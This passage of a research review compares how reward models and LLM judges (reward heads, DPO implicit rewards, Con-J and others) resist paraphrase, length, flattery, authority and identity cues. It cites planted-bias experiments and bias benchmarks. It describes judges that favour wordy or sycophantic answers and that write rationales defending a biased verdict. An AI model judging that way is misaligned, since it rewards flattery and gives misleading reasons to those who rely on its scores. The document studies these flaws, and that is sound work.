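| RewardMATH | RewardBench, mathematics | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7% | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench, code | 60.4% | 64.5% | 74.0% |

On paraphrased UltraFeedback answers, the head beat the implicit reward in every comparison between models with the same base. But the head was already ahead by 10.6 points on the original wording, and paraphrasing lowered both designs' accuracy by between 6 and 7 points. The implicit reward looks more fragile relative to the 50% that guessing would give, because paraphrasing removed nearly half of its advantage over guessing and about a quarter of the head's. Razin and colleagues attribute the gap on the original wording to the same cause, because new test answers are similar in kind to the training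 answers but use different words.

The contrast is much sharper in mathematics. After training on RewardMATH, both designs were about 97% accurate on new pairs from the same source, but on RewardBench's mathematics questions the head reached 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. Models this small probably cannot check mathematics almost without error when they don't write out any steps. The head may instead have learned how correct solutions in these two datasets are typically written. If so, it transferred a surface feature better than the implicit reward did.

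When the test subject differed from the training subject, the implicit reward was often more accurate than the reward head. Models trained on UltraFeedback judged RewardBench's mathematics questions with 73.7% accuracy using an implicit reward and 51.3% using a head, and the implicit reward was also better on code in both settings. On RewardMATH, however, the two designs tied. They also had similar results on UltraFeedback after training in mathematics, but both were at or slightly below chance, so that similarity is little evidence about robustness.

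Razin and colleagues don't explain why implicit rewards sometimes do better than a reward head on a new subject. Their account of token dependence predicts that the head should lose its special advantage there, but not that the implicit reward should lead by 22 points. Accuracy alone can't show whether that lead came from better judgment, because correct and incorrect solutions in a benchmark can also differ in length or layout. Lin and colleagues found that the head did better on nearly all new data, but they tested mainly on conversation, general instructions and summaries, where the subject changes less than between chat and code.

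Models with a reward head also scored the two answers in a pair further apart. On new UltraFeedback pairs, the average gap was 1.01 standard deviations with a head and 0.81 with an implicit reward. Larger gaps can help reinforcement learning, since a policy learns slowly when all its answers get nearly the same reward.

### A score from the word "Yes"

Verdict-token models have no reward head either, but their results on changed wording are close to the head's. In the agreement experiment, they too ranked all the paraphrases correctly. After training on RewardMATH, they were 91.8% accurate on RewardBench's mathematics questions, where the implicit reward was barely better than guessing. Like the head, they did poorly on those questions after training on UltraFeedback, with 49.7% accuracy.

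The calculation for a single training step explains the similarity. Training makes "Yes" more probable after the question about a chosen answer and "No" more probable after the question about a rejected one. With hidden states fixed, the reward of an unseen answer changes by

$$\Delta r \approx \eta\, p(\text{Yes}) \big( \gamma^{+}\, \bar h \cdot h^{+} + \gamma^{-}\, \bar h \cdot h^{-} \big)$$

where each h is now the hidden state after the question. The coefficient γ⁺ lies between 0 and 2, so an unseen answer whose hidden state resembles that of a chosen answer never loses reward through this term. Whether the two answers share any words makes no direct difference, because the only tokens whose probabilities the training adjusts are "Yes" and "No".

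The other coefficient, γ⁻, lies between −2 and 1. When it is positive, resembling a rejected answer raises the reward, so the match with a reward head isn't exact. Razin and colleagues also trained the verdict-token models with a different loss, which trains them to output "Yes" or "No" for each answer separately and doesn't compare the two answers. That makes the small differences between the head and the verdict token in the table hard to interpret. The 40-point difference between the verdict token and the implicit reward in mathematics is too large to attribute to the change of loss alone, although that change could have contributed.

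Robustness to wording therefore depends on how the score is computed. A score computed from the model's hidden state after the whole answer transfers to new wording, whether it uses a reward head or the output matrix's rows for "Yes" and "No". A score computed from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens transfers less well. Without a rationale, a judge like Con-J would also choose its verdict token from a hidden state, so these results give no reason to expect it to be more robust than a scalar reward model.

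### Does an implicit reward have to learn to write?

Other researchers had suggested a different reason why implicit rewards are weak. Raising an answer's implicit reward means making that answer more probable, so the model seems to have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. A correct proof, for example, is usually harder to write than to check. If this explanation were right, implicit rewards should do worst on tasks where writing a correct answer is much harder than checking one.

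Razin and colleagues prove that the argument fails in general. They start with the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The resulting model gives every correct answer a higher implicit reward than every incorrect one, by a margin δ, but its probability of writing a correct answer is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference model's. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3, that limit is about 20. If the reference model found a correct answer once in a million attempts, the new model would find one at most once in 50,000, even though it would rank every correct answer above every incorrect one.

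They tested the point with Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. A route is easy to check by following it, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. The researchers generated networks of ten points and trained a 1-billion-parameter language model, Pythia, to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. On new networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the reward head was 98.0% accurate. When the researchers had the implicit-reward model write one route per network, none was valid, even for the networks in its training data.

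The result rules out the claim that an implicit-reward model must learn to write correct answers before it can recognise them. It also fits the explanation based on tokens, since all the routes use the same ten numbers, so the test contains no new vocabulary. It doesn't show that the double role is harmless in ordinary text, where nobody has a clean list of correct answers.

The gap between the designs could also come from the hidden states in the middle of an answer, which only the implicit reward uses, or from the reference model. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Razin and colleagues trained a head on the average of all hidden states in the answer and, separately, an implicit reward without the reference model. The gap remained in both cases, and also when they changed the learning rate and β.

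### Sensitivity to wording, length and flattery

Sensitivity to wording is a different fault from a bias towards long or flattering answers. A reward model can give every paraphrase of an answer the same score and still score answers that flatter the user higher.

For example, all the preferred answers in the agreement experiment's training data agreed with the statement in the prompt, and the reward head applied this preference to entirely new phrases. That is a success if the developer wanted agreement. If agreement had only coincided by chance with the preferred answers, the same 100% result would mean that the head had learned to reward agreement in any wording, and the implicit reward's failure to transfer the preference would look like an advantage.

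The formula for the head's training step leads to the same conclusion for length. Suppose that hidden states register an answer's length along some direction p, as Fein and colleagues' results suggest for several reward models. Each training pair then changes the head's weight along that direction by

$$\Delta(u \cdot p) = \eta g\; p \cdot (h^{+} - h^{-})$$

If the chosen answers are usually longer, these changes mostly have the same sign, and the head learns to score longer answers higher on any subject. The head generalises well any feature that the hidden states represent clearly, including length.

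Implicit rewards can favour length because they are sums over tokens. In text that the trained model has written, the average contribution of a token can't be negative, because it is a KL divergence. If a token adds 0.01 to the log ratio on average and β is 0.1, an answer of 500 tokens gets a reward of 0.5 and one of 1,000 tokens gets 1.0. *LaSeR* (2025), which proposes a way for a model to score its own reasoning, gives an example of 32 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model to one problem from the mathematics competition AIME. In all 32, the implicit reward rose as the text went on, and longer solutions tended to end with higher rewards. This makes the reward a poor guide to quality, since incorrect solutions in such tasks are generally longer than correct ones.

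A single problem is thin evidence, but a larger study by Park and colleagues (2024) supports the same conclusion. Lamparth and colleagues report that it found only a weak correlation between length and DPO's implicit reward on the kind of preference data used for training, but a substantial one on answers written by the trained policy. After the researchers added a length penalty to the training objective, length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in implicit rewards on such answers in 11 of 12 settings. A test on held-out preference pairs would therefore miss much of the length bias.

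The training signal also affects length bias. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compares policies trained in several ways on scores from the same reward model, which had itself been trained to counteract length bias. DPO and a related method, SimPO, turn the scores into preferences between two answers, and the resulting policies' implicit rewards were higher for longer answers. QRPO and REBEL use the numerical scores directly, and the implicit rewards of their policies showed no such trend. An implicit reward can thus be free of visible length bias even though it is calculated as a sum over tokens.

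None of these length results comes from a comparison with a reward head trained on the same preference pairs. Razin and colleagues measured accuracy and reward gaps, but not the effect of padding or flattery. Comparing the designs on those biases would require paired tests of models whose training is equally well matched.

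## Does writing a rationale make a judge harder to bias?

The most direct evidence comes from Con-J, the judge whose developers claimed it was robust without a reward head. Ye and colleagues trained it with and without rationales on data in which they had planted a bias. When the bias was common enough in the data, the version trained with rationales was less affected. This result supports using rationales but doesn't show that removing the reward head helps, and it comes from an experiment in which every training label was correct.

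The robustness claim comes from the October 2024 version of the paper. A revised version, *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. It reports the same accuracy figures and adds ablations (runs that leave out one part of the method). Its abstract no longer mentions the reward head and claims only that Con-J is more robust than scalar models.

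### How Con-J learns to judge

Con-J starts from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters. The model reads a question and two answers, then writes a rationale followed by the number of the answer it judges better. The preference data record only which answer people chose, so the model has to generate the rationales itself.

For each pair of answers, the untrained model writes eight judgments. A judgment counts as correct if it names the answer that people preferred. All others count as wrong, including those that reach the 512-token limit before naming an answer. Without this rule, Con-J's judgments kept getting longer during training. Ye and colleagues then match correct judgments with wrong ones, which gives up to four training pairs.

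Often all eight verdicts agree, which leaves no opposing judgments to pair. The researchers therefore also tell the model which answer is better and ask it to explain why, once with the true label and once with the false one. This adds one more pair of opposing judgments. Training then uses the ordinary prompt without this hint, so Con-J learns to write unaided what the untrained model wrote after being told the verdict.

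The training method is DPO, applied to judgments instead of answers. For a prompt p, a correct judgment j⁺ and a wrong judgment j⁻, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\eta \log\frac{\pi(j^{+}\mid p)}{\pi_0(j^{+}\mid p)} - \eta \log\frac{\pi(j^{-}\mid p)}{\pi_0(j^{-}\mid p)}\right) - \alpha \log \pi(j^{+}\mid p)$$

Here π₀ is the untrained model, and η has the same role as β in ordinary DPO. The last term, whose weight α is only one millionth, trains the model to imitate correct judgments.

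Imitation alone barely improved the judge. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because correct and wrong judgments look so similar. The judgment "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" is correct for some pairs and wrong for others. A model that only imitates can learn the phrasing without learning when it applies.

### Accuracy on ordinary pairs

Ye and colleagues compared the designs on private commercial data, with about 120,000 pairs for writing tasks and 50,000 each for school mathematics and code:

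| Model | Writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Scalar reward model (pointwise) | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Con-J without rationales | 72.6% | 84.1% | 71.0% |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Con-J, imitation only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |

Con-J's lead over the scalar model is statistically significant only on writing tasks, and rationales can't explain that lead because the version without them did just as well. Ye and colleagues suggest that rationales don't improve accuracy here because the answers often already include their reasoning. That explanation is plausible for mathematics solutions, but less so for poems and headlines.

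Small differences in this table deserve some caution. Removing the imitation term, which has a weight of one millionth, lowered accuracy in mathematics from 85.0% to 81.3%. Ye and colleagues think the term stops correct judgments from becoming less probable during training, but the drop could also be due to results varying by a few points from run to run.

### Planting a bias in the training data

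For the bias experiment, Ye and colleagues used pairs of mathematics solutions in which the preferred solution is correct and the other is wrong. They altered a share γ of the training pairs. For format bias, GPT-4o rewrote the correct solution in simple everyday language and the wrong one in precise mathematical language, with instructions to keep the meaning and length. For verbosity bias, GPT-4o restated the correct solution, and the researchers added the restatement at the end.

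Each judge was tested on unmodified pairs and on pairs with the bias reversed. In the reversed pairs, the correct solution is the formal one, or the wrong solution has the added text. A judge that has learned to rely on the planted feature will do badly on these pairs.

The planted features differ from natural biases. Unlike length in ordinary data, the added restatement always marks the correct solution, whatever the value of γ. It also has a recognisable form, because the prompt asked GPT-4o for a numbered list of key points. A judge could learn to look for a closing list without learning anything about length in general.

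### With and without a rationale

On the reversed pairs, Con-J did significantly better than the version without rationales when γ was above 0.2 for format and above 0.33 for verbosity. On unmodified pairs, the two versions had similar accuracy. Rationales therefore helped only when a sizeable share of the training data contained the bias and following that bias led to wrong answers on the test.

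Similar overall accuracy can hide different errors, however. Ye and colleagues took the judges trained with verbosity bias in every pair (γ = 1) and split the unmodified test pairs by length:

| Judge | Correct answer longer | Correct answer shorter or equal |
|---|---|---|
| Con-J | 68.0% | 58.7% |
| Con-J without rationales | 83.0% | 47.1% |

If the two groups were equally large, the judge without rationales would choose the longer answer in about 68% of pairs, and the judge with rationales in about 55%. Their overall accuracy would be 65% and 63%, respectively. Rationales would have removed most of the preference for length without making the judge more accurate.

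It is unclear how much of this preference came from the planted bias, because Ye and colleagues don't report the same split for judges trained on unaltered data. The judge without rationales may have favoured longer answers anyway. Both judges also learned the training data thoroughly, with over 99% accuracy on the biased pairs. Con-J may therefore have learned the preference for added lists but extended it to ordinary long answers less than the other judge did.

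### With and without a reward head

Con-J also resisted the planted biases better than the scalar model did. But the relevant comparison for the effect of the reward head is between the scalar model and the judge without rationales, which Ye and colleagues plot but don't discuss.

Without a rationale, the correct and wrong judgments differ only in the digit that indicates the better answer. As with the verdict-token reward, the choice between the two digits depends on a linear map of a hidden state. The DPO loss is then close to the loss of a pairwise scalar model whose head comes from pretraining, apart from a correction for the model's preference before DPO training.

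The scalar model and Con-J differ more in their training settings than in their losses. The published version gives a peak learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the scalar model and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for Con-J, which is 18 times lower. It also gives a batch size of 128 examples for the scalar model and 24 for Con-J. The first version gives only the higher learning rate and does not distinguish between the models. A lower learning rate can limit how far a model moves from its pretrained weights, and so how strongly it learns a planted bias. Even a clear gap between the scalar model and the judge without rationales would therefore not show that the reward head caused it.

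### Rationales as a regulariser

Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for Con-J's robustness. One is that learning to write rationales acts as a regulariser, meaning something that discourages a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. They start by splitting the judgment into a rationale c and a verdict v:

$$P(v \mid p) = \sum_c P(v \mid c, p)\,P(c \mid p)$$

They argue that the bias is spread over the rationale and the verdict, and so affects the verdict less directly. The equation doesn't support this, because it holds for any judge, biased or not. Suppose a judge writes a rationale that favours the longer answer in 80% of cases, and its verdict follows the rationale 95% of the time. It then chooses the longer answer with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, so nearly all of the rationale's bias reaches the verdict.

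Their second step is more plausible. Training on both parts gives the loss

$$-\log P(v \mid c, p) - \log P(c \mid p)$$

and the second term pushes the model towards internal representations that also help it write the rationale. This is a loss for imitation, which has almost no weight in Con-J's training, but DPO has a similar effect. A judgment's log ratio is the sum of one part for the rationale and one for the verdict. If a correct judgment already states that answer 2 contains a calculation error, the verdict "1" is almost certain, and its probability can hardly rise. To make the whole judgment more probable, training has to make the rationale more probable.

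Whether writing a rationale protects a judge against bias depends on what the rationale is about. A model can use length to guess which solution is correct, but not to work out that 96 divided by 16 is 6, not 5. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis on training models with written explanations, supports this by reporting that it is much harder for models to produce correct explanations than correct labels from spurious correlations.

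#### An independent test

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, tested the same idea on classification tasks. They chose 1,000 training examples per task so that a spurious feature matched the label perfectly. For example, every offensive post was long and every inoffensive one was short. They trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on either the label alone or a human-written explanation followed by the label. The test examples followed the natural distribution.

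The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell compared with training on data without the planted correlation. The four features are text length, present tense, plural nouns, and membership in a cluster of similar texts.

| Task | Length, labels only | Length, with explanations | Average of four features, labels only | Average of four features, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two sentences makes more sense? | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
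| Is the claim true? | 23.8 | 4.8 | 15.1 | 6.0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 21.8 | 13.0 | 20.3 | 4.9 |
| Is the post offensive? | 28.6 | 21.4 | 11.2 | 4.7 |

On average, explanations reduced the harm in all four tasks, and greatly in two. Ludan and colleagues selected existing texts rather than rewriting them, so a language model's editing style can't explain the result. But the protection against length was uneven, and in the task on offensive posts, the model trained with explanations still lost more than 21 points.

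Explanations helped least on the task most like pairwise judging, choosing the more sensible of two sentences, but there was little to gain there because the model without explanations lost only about 5 points. Without a planted feature, explanations lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points in three of the four tasks. The benefit was greater for larger models, so a result from one 7-billion-parameter judge may understate how much rationales would help a larger one.

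Ludan and colleagues' explanations came from people who knew the reason for the label. The method also worked with model-written explanations, which are closer to Con-J's rationales.

#### Training with reasons or judging with reasons?

Ye and colleagues removed the rationale from both training and use, so their experiment can't distinguish between two possible benefits. Learning to write reasons might change what the model attends to, as the regulariser explanation suggests. Or writing reasons before each verdict might help the judge detect errors it would otherwise miss.

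*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) provides some evidence that reasoning at the time of judging makes a judge harder to bias. It compared a judge with its reasoning mode on and off, with no preference training in between. Under verbosity bias, the judge's consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. Under the other biases tested, reasoning raised consistency from 83–91% to 91–94%.

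A judge like Con-J could therefore be more robust simply because it reasons before giving its verdict. Researchers could test this by making the judge trained with rationales give its verdict immediately. If it remained robust, the benefit would have come from training.

### Pretrained weights as a better starting point

Ye and colleagues' other explanation is that Con-J keeps more of what the base model already knows about good answers. A scalar model gets a new, randomly initialised head and a new task, while Con-J continues to predict text as it did in pretraining. They express this as a penalty for moving the weights θ away from their starting values θ₀:

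$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

They assume that some ideal weights fully encode human values, and that pretrained weights are closer to these than random weights are. They argue that the scalar model has a smaller λ and that part of its initial weights, θ₀, is random.

Only the small head starts out random, so the difference in λ could matter more. Neither model's training loss contains this exact penalty, but DPO compares Con-J with the untrained model throughout training, while the Bradley–Terry loss makes no such comparison. Con-J's low learning rate may also keep it near its starting point. Even if this explanation is right, the head need not be the obstacle, because a developer could also train a scalar model with a lower learning rate or an explicit penalty.

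One result suggests that Con-J relies on the base model. Ye and colleagues examined the reversed-format pairs on which Con-J and the scalar model disagreed after training with γ = 0.33. The untrained base model was right on 85.6% of the pairs that Con-J got right, but on only 49.8% of those that the scalar model got right.

These figures partly follow from how the researchers chose the pairs. Con-J comes from the untrained model and answers the same kind of prompt, so the two will tend to be right on the same questions. But the scalar model shares the pretrained weights too, and it got many questions wrong that the untrained model could answer. At least on these pairs, the scalar model lost some ability in training that Con-J kept.

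Con-J's robustness can't come only from keeping the base model's judgment. With format bias in up to two-thirds of the training pairs, Con-J was still clearly better than the untrained model on unmodified pairs, so it had also learned something useful from the biased data. The judge without rationales was less robust, even though it starts from the same weights and also has no new head. If pretrained knowledge protects Con-J, writing a rationale seems to help the judge use that knowledge.

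This kind of protection depends on the base model's own biases. If the base model already favours long or flattering answers, a judge that stays close to it keeps that bias. Ye and colleagues note that a judge that keeps its earlier standards may also be hard to align with people whose values differ from those standards.

### Reasons written to fit the label

A judge can also use its rationale to defend a biased choice. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the answers' surface form. Con-J's training could encourage this, because with the hint, the model has to find reasons for a verdict it has already been given.

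Suppose annotators chose a long, wrong solution over a short, correct one. If the hint matches their label, the model has to defend the long solution, perhaps by calling it more thorough. If the hint is the opposite, the model may point out the mistake. Training then makes the praise more probable and the valid criticism less probable. Judgments written without a hint have the same problem, because the filter only checks whether the verdict matches the label.

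An example published by Ye and colleagues shows how this could happen. The task is to find the date 30 days before 12 August 2021. One answer explains its reasoning and gives 13 July, while the other just states 12 July. Con-J chose 13 July, praising the detailed explanation and the correct subtraction. The researchers list this verdict as incorrect, but 13 July is the right date, so the label appears to be wrong. If this pair were in the training data, training would suppress the judgment with the correct arithmetic.

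A bias can also be hard to detect in the rationale, because a judge that checked the date and a judge that favors detailed answers could both have given the same two reasons.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, provide evidence that the content of rationales matters, though they trained a policy and not a judge. They added a term to the DPO loss that trains the policy to explain why the preferred answer is better:

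$$-\lambda \log \pi(c \mid x,\; y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}})$$

When the rationales mentioned conciseness, the policy gave much shorter answers than it did after ordinary DPO. Rationales that praise detail might equally make answers longer.

Just and colleagues also analyse how much a rationale adds to what the prompt and answers already reveal about the preference. They find that it adds most when it predicts the preference well and when predictions from the prompt and answers alone tend to be biased. But a rationale can be informative in this sense without giving a good reason. For example, "Answer 1 is better because it is longer" predicts the preference perfectly, but it explicitly teaches a model to favour longer answers.

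Con-J's results weigh against the strongest form of this objection. The judge with rationales was more robust than the one without, which we would not expect if its rationales had mainly defended the planted features. Training on ordinary mathematics data also raised graduate students' average rating of the rationales' correctness from 2.95 to 3.47 out of 5, although agreement between rationale and verdict fell slightly.

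The quality of the training rationales may also matter. In a small experiment, Ye and colleagues trained one judge on 3,181 judgments whose rationales GPT-4o had rated highly and another on the same number with lower-rated rationales. The first judge was 67.6% accurate in mathematics and the second 64.3%, barely above the untrained model's 63.4%. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since a model probably writes better rationales for clearer cases, and the experiment did not measure bias.

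But the bias experiment did not test the case where the objection is most serious, which is when the label itself is wrong. Ye and colleagues added their features to correct solutions, so a valid reason for the label always existed, and the base model could often find it. In ordinary preference data, length bias can come from annotators who chose a longer but worse answer, and any rationale that fits such a label has to be wrong about quality.

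A more demanding experiment would change only the labels, so that a longer, wrong solution wins in a share γ of the training pairs. Running it with and without hints would show whether asking for reasons to fit a known verdict worsens the bias. The experiment should also include writing tasks, because Con-J had its only significant lead in accuracy there and reasons are harder to check than in mathematics.

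## How do reward heads and generative judges compare on the same biases?

Ye and colleagues tested Con-J on two biases they had planted themselves. Broader comparisons test existing judges of both designs on many biases. In the largest of these, the best general-purpose language models were slightly harder to bias than the best scalar reward models, but judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters were not. When researchers trained both designs on similar data, the choice of data mattered far more than whether the model had a reward head.

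### An early result in favour of the head

Park, Jwa and colleagues (*OffsetBias*, 2024) created EvalBiasBench, 80 test cases in which the worse answer has some misleading appeal. They presented each case in both orders, for 160 verdicts. Four scalar reward models picked the right answer in 54 to 75% of cases. Seven of twelve generative judges did worse than guessing, including GPT-3.5 (45%) and four models trained as judges (18 to 38%). Only GPT-4o (87%) did better than all the scalar models.

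Park and colleagues speculated that the training objective explains the difference. A scalar model learns by widening the gap between its scores for good and bad answers, while a generative judge learns to predict tokens.

A simpler explanation is how the test cases were selected. To find biases, the researchers ran six generative judges on existing benchmarks, looked for patterns in their errors, and kept a pattern if most of the judges failed on further examples of it. EvalBiasBench therefore consists of cases that generative judges of early 2024 got wrong, and the researchers didn't use scalar models to select them.

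Four of its six categories also concern understanding the request. In one, the worse answer continues a text supplied by the user instead of doing what the user asked. Only the length and concreteness cases (the latter covering needless detail, figures and citations) clearly involve surface features. On the length cases, a generative judge that Park and colleagues had trained from Llama-3-8B on ordinary preference data was right 76.5% of the time, while FsfairX, a scalar model also based on Llama 3, was right only 41.2% of the time. On concreteness, the scalar model scored 100% and the generative judge 92.9%. Because each category has about 30 verdicts and the models were trained on different data, these results are not good evidence for either design over the other.

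### Twelve biases and eighteen models

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a much larger comparison, JudgeBiasBench, which tests 11 generative judges and 7 scalar reward models. For each of twelve biases, it takes 500 pairs from the human comparisons in the HelpSteer3-Preference data and adds a misleading cue to each pair.

For the seven stylistic biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and weakening or removing it in the better one. For gender and race, the better answer got an opening sentence about the writer's identity. The tests for the other three biases changed only how the prompt presented the answers.

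The table gives bias sensitivity rates, meaning the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, appears both as a judge prompted without further training and as the base of the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2.

| Bias | Cue | Test pairs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-8B as judge | Skywork-V2 on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | worse answer is wordier | 291 | 11.2% | 41.2% | 12.5% |
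| Authority | worse answer cites sources | 380 | 3.1% | 12.9% | 3.5% |
| Beauty | worse answer has attractive formatting | 304 | 22.1% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| Assertiveness | worse answer sounds certain | 351 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 7.0% |
| Sycophancy | worse answer agrees with or flatters the user | 295 | 8.1% | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Sentiment | worse answer has an emotional tone | 397 | 5.5% | 10.6% | 6.5% |
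| Concreteness | worse answer has more figures and technical terms | 362 | 1.7% | 12.5% | 7.8% |
| Gender | better answer begins, for example, "I am a woman" | 327 | 10.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% |
| Race | better answer begins, for example, "I am black" | 297 | 12.7% | 29.5% | 18.0% |
| Bandwagon | prompt claims that most people prefer the worse answer | 500 | 19.5% | 21.7% | – |
| Superficial reflection | "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" before the second, worse answer | 500 | 11.9% | 7.1% | – |
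| Position | worse answer comes first | 500 | 9.6% | 45.8% | – |

The last three cues need two answers side by side, so they don't apply to scalar models that score each answer separately. The published averages therefore cover twelve biases for the judges and nine for the scalar models. Restricting both to the nine shared biases, and weighting each by its number of test pairs as Zhou and colleagues do, gives a fairer comparison:

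| Kind of model | Average bias sensitivity rate on the nine shared biases |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models prompted as judges | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 8.5%, Kimi-K2 9.1%, DeepSeek-R1 12.0%, o4-mini 14.1%, Qwen3-8B 20.8%, Qwen2.5-7B 24.6%, GPT-3.5 34.5% |
| Generative judges with special training | Selene Mini 27.6%, JudgeLM 33.7%, Auto-J 46.7%, Prometheus 2 51.8% |
| Scalar reward models | Skywork-V2 on Qwen3-8B 11.4%, Skywork-V2 on Llama-3.1-8B 11.4%, five others 20.6–26.6% |

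Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats the two best scalar models by about three points, although it is probably far larger than either. All four specially trained judges did worse than every scalar model. Three of these judges are older designs on older base models, but the fourth, Selene Mini, is built on Llama-3.1-8B, as are several of the scalar models.

Comparing the two versions of Qwen3-8B comes closest to isolating the effect of the reward head. The scalar version was about half as sensitive to bias as the prompted judge (11.4% against 20.8%), and on length the difference was almost 29 points. But the scalar version was also trained on a large, carefully filtered set of preferences, and Zhou and colleagues attribute its robustness to that data. A model with a reward head can therefore have low bias, but we can't tell from this comparison whether a judge trained on the same preferences would have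 done as well.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that strong reasoning protects generative judges, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are among the most robust. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, which has no separate reasoning mode, did better than DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini on the shared biases. General ability, which usually comes with size, could explain the ranking equally well.

The conclusion that scalar models are particularly prone to gender and race bias is also uncertain. Three scalar models from AllenAI had very high bias rates, from 33 to 55%, but both Skywork-V2 models were less sensitive to these cues than the prompted Qwen3-8B. The cue is ambiguous because a judge might mark down an AI system's answer that begins with "I am a woman" for including an irrelevant and untrue statement. Comparing "I am a woman" with "I am a man" would separate this reaction from discrimination.

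#### A filter that may favour generative judges

Adding a cue can accidentally change which answer is better. To catch this, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each altered pair in the nine shared categories, and kept only the pairs where Gemini's verdict matched the original human choice. This removed 1,496 of 4,500 pairs.

The filter relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a generative judge. It removes pairs in which the rewrite actually changed which response was better, but it also removes pairs in which the cue misled Gemini. If the same pairs tend to mislead other language models, the filter makes the test easier for them than for scalar models.

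The gender and race tests suggest that the filter removed more than accidental reversals. The only change in those tests was an opening sentence, which could hardly make the better answer worse in substance, yet the filter removed 376 of 1,000 pairs. Gemini had either reacted to the cue or disagreed with the human annotators from the start. Two human experts checked 100 of the pairs that passed and found the order of quality preserved in 97, but nobody reported checking the rejected pairs.

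The bias sensitivity rate also ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts when the cues were present, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became right. For Skywork-V2 on Llama, the counts were 288 and 243, and the difference is not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 lost 1,087 and gained 118. For the most robust models of either design, many of the lost verdicts may therefore be close calls that any rewording could change, and a three-point gap between these models means little.

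#### Judges of 2026

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini are no longer among the strongest models, and more recent audits disagree about how much has changed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences. It measured verbosity bias at 0.010 or lower for every judge and below 0.005 for 17 of them, which would make length a minor problem.

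*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) ran twelve bias tests and found a less favourable result. It counted how many verdicts per 100 changed when a cue was added, beyond the changes expected by chance. The median for five judges from 2026 was 9.7, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the authority test, GPT-6.1 Sol changed 32 verdicts per 100, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed 14, and GPT-4o changed 12. So two years of progress in general ability had not made judges reliably harder to bias. These counts include changes in either direction, so they are not comparable with bias sensitivity rates.

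### Training both designs against bias

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges of both designs from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They started from an existing preference dataset and had GPT-4o write additional bad answers, each with a subtle error and one of the misleading features, such as an invented authority or a very confident tone. GPT-4o then checked that the original preferred answer was better than each new answer, and this check eliminated 11.9% of the new answers.

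The scalar model learned to score the preferred answer above all the bad ones at once. With r⁺ as the score of the preferred answer, r⁻ that of the ordinary rejected answer and r̃ᵢ those of the answers with added cues, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r^{+}/\tau}}{e^{r^{+}/\tau} + e^{r^{-}/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\tilde r_i/\tau}}$$

This loss, called InfoNCE, is the Bradley–Terry loss when there is a single rejected answer and τ = 1. Zhou and colleagues set τ to 0.5. At that value, if the preferred answer scores 2, the ordinary rejected answer 1 and an answer with a cue 1.5, the loss is 0.41. If the cue raises its answer's score to 2.5, the loss rises to 1.35, so training pushes that score back down.

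The generative judge was first trained to imitate a small number of rationales written by GPT-4o, based on 100 examples for each bias. It was then trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted one. The reward did not depend on the rationale's content.

The table compares these models with versions trained without the extra bad answers. The ordinary scalar models used a hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred answer's score exceeds the other answer's by a fixed margin.

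| Model | Training data | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, pairs with cue | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | with bias examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Reward head, Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Reward head, Qwen2.5-7B | with bias examples | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Reward head, Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
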